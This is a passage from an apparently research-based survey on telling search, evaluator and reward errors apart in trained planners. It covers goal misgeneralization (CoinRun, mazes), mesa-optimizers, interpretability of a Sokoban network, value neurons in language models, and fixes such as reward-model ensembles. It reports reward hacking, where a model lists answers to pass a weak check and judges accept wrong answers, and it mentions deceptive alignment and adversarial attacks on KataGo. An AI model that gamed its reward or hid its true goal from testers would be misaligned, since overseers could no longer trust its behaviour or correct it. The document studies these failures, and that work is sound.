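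These results alone don't show that a training reward caused the behaviour in GPT-5 mini, because outsiders don't know which checks OpenAI used to set its reward. The researchers therefore trained two copies of another model that differed only in the program used to check answers for the reward. One program used the original train names, and the other used renamed trains. Partway through training, the copy trained with the original names developed a gap between the share of its answers that passed the ordinary check and the share that passed after renaming, while the other copy's gap stayed close to zero.

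The controlled runs are good evidence of a reward error. A list and a real rule earn the same reward under the original check, although the task asks for a rule. If the model had misjudged what would earn reward, its answers would have failed the check, but the lists passed. Changing only the reward stopped the model from giving lists. The main limitation is that all the evidence comes from one kind of logic puzzle.

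### When the gold judge is wrong

An independent judge is also only a proxy for U. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't detect differences between the gold model's labels and what people want. They mention an earlier case in which a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If people mistake this for a real grasp, a gold model that copies their judgments perfectly will make the same mistake.

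Yang and colleagues reply that a judge with a fixed bias would shift the whole gold curve up or down but could not make it fall while the training judge's score rises. The argument works only if the bias affects all answers equally. Suppose a gold judge takes 10 points off any answer with bullet points, and training raises the share of such answers from 20% to 90%. The gold score falls by 7 points even if the quality is unchanged. Yang and colleagues accept that the curves alone can't exclude a judge whose errors change as the model changes. They also examined which criteria the training judge had wrongly marked as met and how the answers had changed. Both analyses pointed to formulaic answers.

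The opposite mistake, concluding that a faulty reward is sound, is more dangerous because the gold judge may make the same errors as the reward. Zhou had Gemma 3 12B, a model from a different developer, grade the answers from the GSM8K experiment. Its error rates imply that it would have passed about 81% of the answers before training and 93% afterwards. A tester who used it as the gold judge would have seen both the reward and the gold score rise and concluded that the reward was sound, even though true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Even when judges from three model families had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

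A rising gold curve is weak evidence for a reward when the gold judge works the same way as the training judge. If an answer key or exact solution exists, the tester should use that instead. Otherwise, Wahi recommends stating what the independent measure actually assesses and not treating it as the truth.

Changing how a judge checks answers can help more than changing the model. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer while checking it, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1%. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems itself. In the programming experiment, the smallest judge became slightly less reliable when it had to commit to its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong.

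## Finding an evaluator hidden inside a network

The tests for evaluator errors require the tester to read the score V that a planner gives each plan. In a chess program or a robot planner, a separate component produces this score. But a network trained only to choose actions may learn to plan internally, in which case its code contains no search routine or evaluator to inspect. The tester has to infer the evaluator from the network's behaviour or find it in the network's activations.

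### Objectives that nobody wrote

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary for this problem. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A trained network that is itself an optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective. The base objective is the one that training used to select the network, which in reinforcement learning is normally the expected total of the reward R.

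Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Training keeps any objective that leads to high reward in the training environment. In an example from the paper, a network learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red.

| Object | Reward for reaching a door | Score for reaching something red |
|---|---|---|
| Red door (the only kind in training) | 1 | 1 |
| Blue door | 1 | 0 |
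| Red object that is not a door | 0 | 1 |

The two objectives give the same score in every training situation, so high reward can't show which one the network learned. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, a network that learned to seek red objects would skilfully navigate to the furniture.

Hubinger and colleagues divide the problem of getting the right objective into two parts. Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the programmers intend, and a failure here is a reward error. Inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective, and a failure here usually leads to evaluator errors. But a network could also make an evaluator error with exactly the right objective, for example by choosing badly because it mispredicts where a corridor leads.

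Behaviour alone does not show that a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching for a good way to do this. A network can likewise act as if it had a goal while following rules that training selected. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective, which only an optimizer has, from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from a system's actions. Any system, even a bottle cap, has some behavioural objective.

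### The dispute over inner and outer alignment

Some alignment researchers extend the term inner alignment to planners that have a separate learned value function, such as AlphaZero-type programs. These planners compare plans using only the value function's output. The reward arrives after the planner has acted, and the training algorithm uses it to adjust the value function. A programmer could therefore write a perfect reward and still get a planner that chooses bad plans.

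An early version of this argument described the problem as the value function differing from the reward function. Critics objected that the two are different kinds of function and should not match, because reward covers only the present moment and value covers everything still to come. A value function is correct if it predicts the total reward. Defenders of the argument can accept this and say instead that the value function may misjudge how much reward a plan will earn. Inner misalignment in such a planner is then an evaluator error.

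A harder objection to answer is that many goals are compatible with the same rewards, and outside the training environment there may be no fact about which of them the rewards specify. If an operator presses a button whenever a robot does well, the rewards fit both the goal of pleasing the operator and the goal of getting the button pressed. If R is a program that can score any outcome, the tester can run it on the new situation. But if R consists of people's judgments, the tester has to work out what those people would have said, and they may not agree. Without an answer, the tester has nothing to check V against, and calling the failure inner or outer misalignment doesn't help explain it.

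When R is clear, training records can help distinguish the two kinds of error. If the bad behaviour occurred in training and earned high reward, the error is in the reward. If it appeared only in new situations, where R would have scored it low, the network probably learned to do the right thing in training for the wrong reason.

### Moving the coin

A tester can check which goal a network has learned by changing the environment so that the reward and the suspected goal call for different actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used this test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to give the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a network stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

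| Environment | Training | Test | Usual behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, a platform game | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place | Runs to the end and ignores the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Goes to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | The target is a yellow line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red line | Goes to the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
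| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the last chests |

The CoinRun network got 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In the test it still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, so it could still play. It missed the coin less often than a player who couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on its behavior. In the last environment, only opening a chest earns a reward and each chest uses up one key, so half the keys in the test were useless. The network sometimes even tried to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory.

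The maze with the line is a weaker case. Training rewarded the network for reaching a yellow line, and the test made it choose between a yellow gem and a line that wasn't yellow. Going to the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines.

More than one hidden goal can explain the same behaviour. The CoinRun network might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of each level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these goals by making the wall permeable. The network reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it each time.

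This result also shows that a network's official value estimates can mislead a tester. The researchers had trained the network with an actor-critic method, so it had a critic. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the network passed through. A tester who relied on the critic would have predicted that the network would stop at the wall. The critic had guided the training, but the network did not use it to choose actions, so the critic was not the evaluator at run time.

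The experiments don't show that the network had an evaluator. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, which their work does not demonstrate. A habit of moving right would produce the same results as an internal search for plans that end further to the right.

### How rare the telling situations can be

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the CoinRun result and found that training with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level was enough for the network to collect coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had already found a large improvement when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins.

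A little variety in training is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar grid worlds and varied the share of training levels that they call distinguishing levels. In a distinguishing level, at least one plan that is best for a tempting substitute goal is not best for the reward.

With standard training, the networks kept pursuing the substitute until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing in two of the worlds, one where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner and one where it collects keys to open chests. In the third world, where the cheese usually lies on a dish, they kept pursuing it until about 1% of the levels were distinguishing.

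A simple bound explains why training can miss the problem. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels is distinguishing. A network that always pursues the substitute goal loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so

average loss in training ≤ α

If 1% of levels are distinguishing, the network's average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training rarely gets closer to the optimum than that, so a good training score is little evidence that the network learned the right goal.

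The tester has to guess a substitute goal before designing levels that expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a search that needs no guess, in which an automatic adversary looks for levels where the network earns much less than the best possible reward. In most of their experiments, the adversary selected distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the original mix. But the search is limited to levels the adversary can draw or create, and it requires knowing the best possible reward. In the world with keys and chests, one version estimated that reward from the network's own best attempts, which were poor, and failed to pick out the distinguishing levels.

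### A wrong target or a noisy estimate

A network that goes to the wrong object may have the wrong target, or it may be estimating the right target badly. Both are evaluator errors if V ranks the plans differently from R, but they lead to different patterns of choices.

Suppose one evaluator estimates the reward for doors, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Another evaluator scores redness without noise. The table shows how often each would choose the first object over the second.

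| Choice | Reward | Noisy estimate of the reward | Redness as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue door or red vase | 1 or 0 | 76% | 0% |
| Blue door or blue vase | 1 or 0 | 76% | 50% |
| Red door or blue door | 1 or 1 | 50% | 100% |

Noise of any size can't make the worse object win more than half the time if the errors on both objects come from the same distribution. A network that reliably chooses the worse object therefore has a systematic error. The wrong target also affects choices between options with equal reward, as in the last row.

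The difference matters because a wrong goal does more harm in a more skilled network. The network can use everything it has learned to reach outcomes its designers would never want, whereas a noisy estimate mostly causes accidents.

The tester has to rule out that the network was just lost before calling its pursuit competent. Langosco and colleagues did this in a small grid by asking whether the observed path was more likely to come from a goal-seeker heading for some square or from a fixed rule that could produce any behavior.

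| Behaviour | −log probability under a goal-seeker | −log probability under a fixed rule | Probability of a goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | over 99.9% |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | over 99.9% |
| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 7% |

Lower numbers mean the explanation fits better. The method correctly classifies the second row as skilled pursuit of the wrong square and the third as a loss of skill. It requires a list of all the goals the network might have, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

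Learned errors can also be consistent without reflecting a meaningful target. Training can leave noise in the weights that gives an object the same wrong score every time. Repeating the same choice won't reveal this, but testing new objects and newly trained networks will. A real target should apply to other objects that share the relevant feature, and it should reappear when the designers retrain from a different random start, as the wrong goals reported by Langosco and colleagues did.

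Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a much larger scale. They trained 108 networks to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes. Twelve were trained on one goal throughout, and the other 96 were then trained on a new goal in a second stage. Brown and Young then placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one each network reached first, with 100 attempts for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

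They fitted a score to every object for each network, such that

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Under this formula, a network that chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, so the networks' choices in unfamiliar mazes were far from random.

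Fixed but arbitrary scores would also be consistent, so the better evidence for a wrong target is that the scores followed the training history. Networks favoured objects that shared features with their training goals, and features of a first-stage goal kept their influence after a second stage that no longer rewarded them. If the two goals shared a feature, the network valued the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

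These results are more about preferences than mistakes. For a network with a single training goal, only 23 of the 276 pairs include that goal, and in the rest the reward favours neither object. The results also show that it is hard to predict which feature will matter. Shape generally influenced these networks more than colour, while the network of Langosco and colleagues usually followed colour.

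### When behaviour cannot settle the question

No behavioural test can distinguish two evaluators that rank all the available plans in the same order. Tests on more objects or in more unusual mazes narrow the possibilities, but only among goals the tester thought to distinguish.

Even a clear result leaves several explanations open. A network that walks past the coin may have a different target, or it may fail to recognize a coin in the middle of a level. It may also be predicting reward as well as it can from the wall, which was a perfect sign of reward throughout training but is a bad one in the new levels. With fixed weights, a network that values the wall and one that takes the wall as a sign of reward will make the same choices. If training continued in the new levels, both might change, and the speed of the change would be only weak evidence of which network the tester started with.

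The behavioural test also assumes that the network acts the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for a possible mesa-optimizer that is capable enough to act as if it had the right objective during training while keeping a different one. The networks in the maze experiments show no sign of anything like this, but a tester who relied on behaviour would miss it.

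A tester could resolve some of these cases by finding activations that represent the competing plans and altering them to see whether the choice changes. In KataGo, researchers found channels that respond to loops of stones but did not alter those channels.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The most detailed attempt so far studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has 1.29 million weights and learned by reinforcement learning, without a world model or a search routine in its code. It loses 0.1 points for every step, gains 1 for placing a box on a target, loses 1 for removing one, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

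In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) first looked for plans using probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict something from a network's activations. One probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they altered the activations to make the probe predict a different direction, the network changed its action to match 49% of the time. They found no sign that the network assigned a value to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it did not compare several plans and choose the best.

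In the follow-up paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a simpler way to read the network's plans. They examined all 96 channels in its memory, each with one number per square of the board, and found that 59 store parts of a path. If a "push right" channel is strongly active at a square, the plan includes pushing a box right from there.

To test these labels, the researchers erased what selected channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute those values from the current picture of the board. This removes the memory of the plan but keeps whatever the network can work out immediately.

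| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row controls for the number of channels erased, since erasing 59 channels might do more damage than erasing 37 regardless of what they contained. With equal numbers, erasing path channels still did about four times as much damage.

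Erasing a plan shows that the network depends on it, but a broken network can fail for many reasons. Replacing the plan with a different one is a stricter test, because the network then has to do something specific to pass. The researchers tried this on 10,000 moves.

| What they changed | Changes that produced an intended alternative action |
|---|---|
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Channels for the player's own movements | 53.2% |
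| Both | 88.1% |
| Channels for the next action only | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Earlier probe for box movements | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for the player's movements | 20.7% |

The 82.5% for the earlier box probe counts a success if any of three alternative directions worked. The channels for the player's movements matter only when the player is not pushing a box, which partly explains their lower score. The channels for the next action had the largest effect, but they only pass on a decision already made in other channels, so a strong effect on behaviour is not enough to make something an evaluator.

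The network builds its plans from both ends, with some weights starting a path at each box and each target and others extending these paths one square at a time. When a path reaches a wall, the activation turns negative, and the negative signal spreads back along the path and erases it, so the network can try another. If a box has two possible paths, the more active direction suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good paths, the network normally selected one within a few steps, but when the researchers removed the connections that carry this suppression, both stayed active.

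To test how the network erases bad paths, they also made the negative signals positive. When a path was about to fade, this change kept it active 85.1% of the time in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% of the time in those for the next few moves. In one level, the altered network planned a route straight through a wall.

### Whether the path activations are a value function

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the path activations also work somewhat like a value function. Targets and obstacles send positive and negative signals along the paths, and their strength determines which path survives. But the signals don't match the reward. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, so a longer path should score lower, but the activations don't encode path length.

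The network still tends to take the shorter path, because it builds each path one square at a time and usually connects the shorter one first. To separate length from timing, the researchers used a level with one path of 13 squares and another of 7. When they wrote all but two squares of each path into the network's memory, the network took the longer path. When they left three squares to complete on the longer path and two on the shorter, it took the shorter.

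The six extra pushes lose 0.6 points, so R ranks the shorter path higher. The activations ranked the longer one higher, so this is an evaluator error by the same comparison that works for robots and translation systems. In ordinary levels the search usually completes the shorter path first, which masks the error, much as a weak beam search masks a translation model's high score for empty output. The loss is also small compared with the 10 points earned for finishing a level.

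Calling these activations a "value function" is too strong if the term means an estimate of total future reward. They leave out the penalty applied at every step, and the competition between paths has built-in biases. For example, down wins a tie with right because its connections are stronger. The critic is a separate output of the same network, and the researchers think it probably estimates value by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the critic's estimate could reflect a path's length even though length doesn't affect the choice between paths.

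"Evaluator" is a better fit, because the activations determine which of two plans the network carries out. But the activations are also the plans themselves. A strongly active square is a proposed move, and its activation also makes the network more likely to choose that move. There may therefore be no clear answer to whether the search missed a plan or the evaluator underrated it. If the activations along a path fade before the path connects, the network has stopped searching that path and scored it low in the same step.

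Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the network as a mesa-optimizer whose learned objective differs harmlessly from the reward. They have good evidence for internal planning, including paths that compete and a way to abandon bad ones. The case for an explicit objective is weaker. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches for plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. This network's preference for short paths comes from the speed at which paths grow, and no activation represents that preference. A tester looking for a stored objective would have missed it, although it affects most of the network's choices.

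The researchers trained four more networks of the same design from different random starts and found the same kinds of channels and connections, so the finding doesn't depend on one training run. It may not carry over to other designs or games. Even in the original network, 21 channels have no clear meaning, and the researchers can't explain what determines when it switches between boxes. Moving an obstacle or the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

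### Value-related neurons in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something similar in models that solve mathematics problems. A language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers at each layer, and they call each position in this list a neuron. They trained a probe to predict from one layer whether the model's final answer would be correct, then removed the inputs the probe relied on least. The probe predicted about as well as before with less than 1% of the neurons left, which they call value neurons.

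The predictions are useful but not very accurate. Before the model has written anything, the average AUROC over four models and two sets of questions was 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it did better than the neurons. The probe may therefore be partly detecting how hard the question looks at this stage. At the end of the answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

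A second probe predicted whether each new paragraph had raised or lowered the chance of success. Xu and colleagues estimated the true change by sampling many completions of the solution from just before and just after the paragraph, and kept only changes of more than 0.3. A small set of neurons was again enough to make the prediction. Xu and colleagues call these dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected.

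This second probe can guide a search. When it chose among four candidates for each new paragraph, three models solved an average of 72.3% of a set of competition problems, compared with 66.1% for random choice. The probe is an evaluator in this set-up, but the researchers attached it from outside. The gain shows that the activations contain information about success, but not that the model uses this information when it writes without the probe.

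To test whether value neurons play a causal role, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model to zero and gave the model the same kind of problems. It had solved 75.2% before the change.

| Neurons set to zero (1% of one layer) | Problems solved, average over four layers | Worst layer |
|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% | 1.2% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% | 73.4% |
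| Neurons that best predict the next word | 76.4% | 75.2% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% | 61.6% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a method for finding important weights | 65.8% | 48.2% |

The value neurons clearly matter for solving these problems, but this could be because they help the model evaluate its progress or because they carry something else the calculation needs. The fall to 1.2% in one layer fits the second explanation better, because a model that had lost only its ability to evaluate approaches should still solve many easy problems where the first approach works.

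As evidence for the first explanation, Xu and colleagues tested whether the effect was specific to reasoning. Zeroing the value neurons in one layer cut accuracy on three sets of reasoning problems by 16 to 40 percentage points. Accuracy on two sets of factual questions changed little, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. They ran this test on a layer where the model still solved 37% of the competition problems, not on the layer where it solved almost none.

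General damage could produce the same contrast, because reasoning takes many more words than recalling a fact. If the damage caused a mistake that ruined the answer in 0.2% of words, a 500-word solution would avoid such a mistake with probability 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or 37%, while a 5-word answer would avoid one 99% of the time.

The researchers call their causal evidence preliminary. They note that training the probe on different answers might change which neurons are selected, and that some of the selected neurons may have unusually large activations. Removing neurons of that kind is known to disrupt a model. Zeroing several groups of them did less harm, at most 11.4 points on any of the three sets of problems, but this does not rule out some overlap with the selected neurons.

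An experiment like the one on Sokoban would be more informative. The tester could take a problem with two workable methods, raise the value neurons' activity while the model considers one method and lower it while it considers the other, then check whether the model switches methods and still solves the problem. If it does, the neurons are part of how the model chooses between plans. If its answers only get worse, the neurons may just hold numbers that the calculation depends on.

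## Choosing a repair that fits the cause

A repair aimed at the wrong part of a planner may do nothing, and it can also make the behaviour worse.

| Repair | If the search is at fault | If the evaluator is at fault | If the reward is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search more | May find the better plan | Often finds plans that the evaluator overrates even more | Finds plans that earn more of the wrong reward |
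| Improve the evaluator | The better plan is still missing | Ranks the plans correctly | Pursues the wrong reward more effectively |
| Revise the reward | The better plan is still missing | Can hide the error and distort other choices | Makes the right plan earn the most, once the evaluator has learned the new reward |

The harm from revising a sound reward is easy to miss because the revision can correct the robot's original choice. A high enough penalty for breakage makes the cup-carrying robot take the slow route, which scores 4, even if its evaluator still underestimates the risk. Suppose a designer who blames the reward raises the penalty from 20 to 50. On another errand, the alternative to the slow route takes 4 minutes and has a 5% risk of breakage, which the evaluator estimates correctly. Under the old penalty, this alternative scored 10 − 4 − 0.05 × 20 = 5 and was the right choice.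 Under the new one it scores 3.5, so the robot takes the slow route and wastes two minutes.

Search errors are the simplest to repair, with either a larger budget or better candidates, such as the demonstrations that Jia and colleagues added to their planners' searches. The other two kinds of error have more possible repairs.

### Stopping a search where it does harm

Sometimes a planner can make better decisions with the same flawed evaluator. *Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) changes minimax to track how likely each score is to be wrong. The program evaluates each position directly and also searches below it, then keeps the result with the lower estimated error.

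The estimates follow the same reasoning as the two-move calculation for search pathology. Suppose the evaluator is wrong about 10% of positions, and the program looks two moves ahead to choose between moves A and B. After move A, both of the opponent's replies appear to lose for the opponent. Search therefore rates A as a win, with an error of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, because misjudging either reply would change the result. Evaluating the position after A directly gives the same result with an error of 10%, so the program uses the direct evaluation. After move B, one of the opponent's replies appears to win and the other to lose. Search therefore rates B as a loss, which is wrong only if the evaluator misjudged the reply that appears to win and not the other. The error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, which is below 10%, so the program uses the search result. It then rates the current position as won, which is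 wrong only if A and B both really lose. The probability of that is 0.10 × 0.91 = 9.1%. Ordinary minimax reaches the same conclusion with an error of 0.19 × 0.91 = 17.3%.

Zuckerman and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 boards of Pearl's game, with an evaluator that was wrong 20% of the time. At depth 7, the method made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax. With a more natural evaluator, based on the share of winning squares, minimax got worse with depth and the method did not. On Nau's incremental game, where deeper search helps anyway, the two did about equally well. The researchers also mixed the two games by randomly re-marking some squares of the incremental game. With the natural evaluator, the method did better than minimax once the chance of re-marking a square reached about half. In a simplified version of kalah, it won more games than minimax at every depth tested.

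Both programs searched to the same depth in these comparisons, which favors the new method. Chess programs normally use alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the result. The new method has to visit those branches to estimate its errors, so it searches less deeply in the same amount of time. Zuckerman and colleagues expect this to be a serious disadvantage in games where depth helps.

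The method also assumes errors are independent, but an evaluator that misjudges one position is likely to misjudge the positions that follow from it. If the program assumed KataGo's network was equally reliable everywhere, it could keep the network's confident score for a looped group of stones and discard the result of a deeper search that had found the capture. This repair therefore suits evaluators with scattered errors, but could make large systematic errors worse.

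### Backtracking from a verifier's mistakes

When a verifier guides a language model step by step, an early mistake can remove every route to a right answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets the search return to earlier steps.

Their aim is to sample good answers in the right proportions, instead of just finding one. The usual method picks each next step with a probability proportional to

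model's probability of the step × verifier's estimate for the result

This works perfectly if the estimates are exact, but small errors build up. Suppose a model writes strings of the letters a, b and c at random, and any string without a c is acceptable. The verifier scores strings correctly except that it overrates those ending in a by 10%. The method then picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. In a string of 400 letters, this adds about 10 a's to the expected 200, which is within the normal variation between strings. In a string of 10,000 letters, it adds 238 to the expected 5,000, nearly five standard deviations, so almost every string has more a's than the method should normally produce.

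Their algorithm, VGB, adds one option, which is to delete the last step. The weight for going back is the verifier's estimate for the current partial answer. The weight for each step forward is the same product as before. (At every turn, the algorithm also has a 50% chance of staying where it is, which the proof requires.)

Suppose a partial answer has two possible next steps, each with a model probability of one half, and the verifier correctly scores their results at 0.1 and 0.5. The forward weights are then 0.05 and 0.25. Their sum, 0.3, is also the true value of the partial answer, so with a correct estimate the algorithm would go back on half of its moves from there. If the verifier overrates the partial answer at 0.6, the algorithm goes back on 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, of those moves. The overrating makes the algorithm enter this partial answer more often but also back out of it more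 often. In the long run the two effects cancel, and the finished answers appear in the right proportions.

Rohatgi and colleagues proved this for a verifier whose estimates are all within a fixed factor of the truth, provided an exact check scores the finished answers. The number of moves required grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. Because the algorithm may stop partway through an answer and have to restart, the total rises to roughly the cube of the length, although a small change brings it back to the square. Without the exact check, the proportions can't become fully correct, but the error no longer grows with length.

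The experiments were small. In one, a language model completed strings of balanced brackets, and none of the standard methods tested did better than VGB on both accuracy and variety. In another, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions. The lengths of VGB's test cases were closer to the correct distribution than the usual method's, with an error of 70 rather than 92. Their data types were slightly further from the correct distribution, but chance could explain that difference. VGB usually needed more computation. The experiments stopped at the first finished answer, which saves time but can distort the proportions that the proof guarantees.

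VGB corrects only mistakes in judging unfinished answers. If the final check accepts programs that pass weak tests, VGB will produce such programs in exactly the proportions set by the check.

### Training on positions the evaluator misjudges

Changing the search leaves the evaluator's errors in place. To remove them, developers need training examples of the positions it gets wrong, which ordinary self-play rarely produces.

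*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) proposes a way to find them automatically in chess. It changes how Monte Carlo tree search handles the opponent's moves, leaving the program's own moves as usual. Once the search has visited a position where the opponent is to move a set number of times, for example 5, it freezes the share of visits each reply has received. It then picks replies in those proportions, however badly they turn out. In effect, the program plans against an opponent who thinks only briefly, so it favours positions that look different after a long search than after a short one.

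In one training game, this search entered a position that the network scored as almost even, at 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1. The true score was about −0.82, a clear loss for the side that chose the position. An ordinary search would have avoided it, so the network would never have trained on it.

Joshi tested the search in queen odds chess, where the program starts without its queen and plays a weaker opponent.

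| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The fall in the middle column is another case where more search led to worse results. Joshi attributes it to the assumption that the opponent will play as well as the program. This is an evaluator error as defined here, because the planner's scores are based on wrong predictions of the opponent's replies. Correcting those predictions made extra search useful again.

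In ordinary chess, Joshi compared the two searches with settings suited to producing training games. Search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17, a lead of 70 Elo points. With only 100 games, the real lead could be from about 20 to 120 points. The larger claim, that networks would learn faster from these games, is untested because Joshi proposed a training schedule but did not run it. The method also relies on a longer search to recognize the misjudged positions, and even a search of a billion visits failed on some of KataGo's losing positions.

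KataGo's developer instead took misjudged positions from the attacks. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from hand-written positions with loops, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained networks defended well against the original attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. The second defence was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo then trained against them. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer.

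| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Games won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Loop positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Loop positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the same series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
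| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 network had trained on positions from both of the attacks that beat the December 2023 network, but a new cyclic attack still won more than half of its games against it. The "gift" attack exploits an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

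The defences did make attacks harder. The original cyclic attack won 97% of games against an undefended network at 4,096 visits, whereas the separately trained attack in the table won 4%. But the networks seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of loop without learning the general principle. The new attacks varied the size of the loop and the stones inside it, differences that barely matter to a human player. Finding new attacks to train against was the bottleneck. In the nine-round series, it took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

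Testing an evaluator on the positions used to repair it is therefore a poor way to tell whether the repair worked. Each new version of KataGo, for example, would have passed such a test.

### Revising a reward and limiting its use

When designers know what a reward gets wrong, the best repair is to correct the reward. They can add the missing penalty for a broken cup, or rename the trains before checking a rule about them. They should then repeat the ranking check on outcomes they didn't use to make the correction. They should also retrain whatever learned from the old reward, because until then the evaluator still predicts that reward and the planner still optimizes for it.

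A learned reward model is harder to correct because nobody has a list of its mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data from different random starts, on the assumption that they would make different mistakes. They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

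score = average − λ × variance

Suppose all five models give a plain answer 6 points. Four of them give a flawed answer 5 points, but the fifth gives it 15 because the answer exploits a mistake in that model.

| Combined score | Plain answer | Flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 7 |
| Lowest | 6 | 5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 6 | −1 |

The average still prefers the flawed answer, because one large mistake can outweigh four correct scores.

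Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment, using a larger reward model to provide the "gold" scores. They ran it once with correct training labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped, because human judges disagree at least that often. The results below all come from reward models with 44 million parameters.

| | Correct labels | 25% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, average | No overoptimization | Overoptimization |
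| Best-of-n, lowest score or disagreement penalty | No overoptimization | No overoptimization |
| Best-of-n, gain in final gold score over a single model | Up to about 30% | Up to about 75% |
| PPO, lowest score or disagreement penalty | Less overoptimization | Less overoptimization |
| The same with a small KL penalty | No overoptimization | No overoptimization |

The best-of-n results extend only to 12,500 samples, so a decline could still appear with more. The ensemble repaired an evaluator in the best-of-n experiments and a reward in the PPO experiments.

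With the KL penalty, the reward for each answer becomes

reward − β × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

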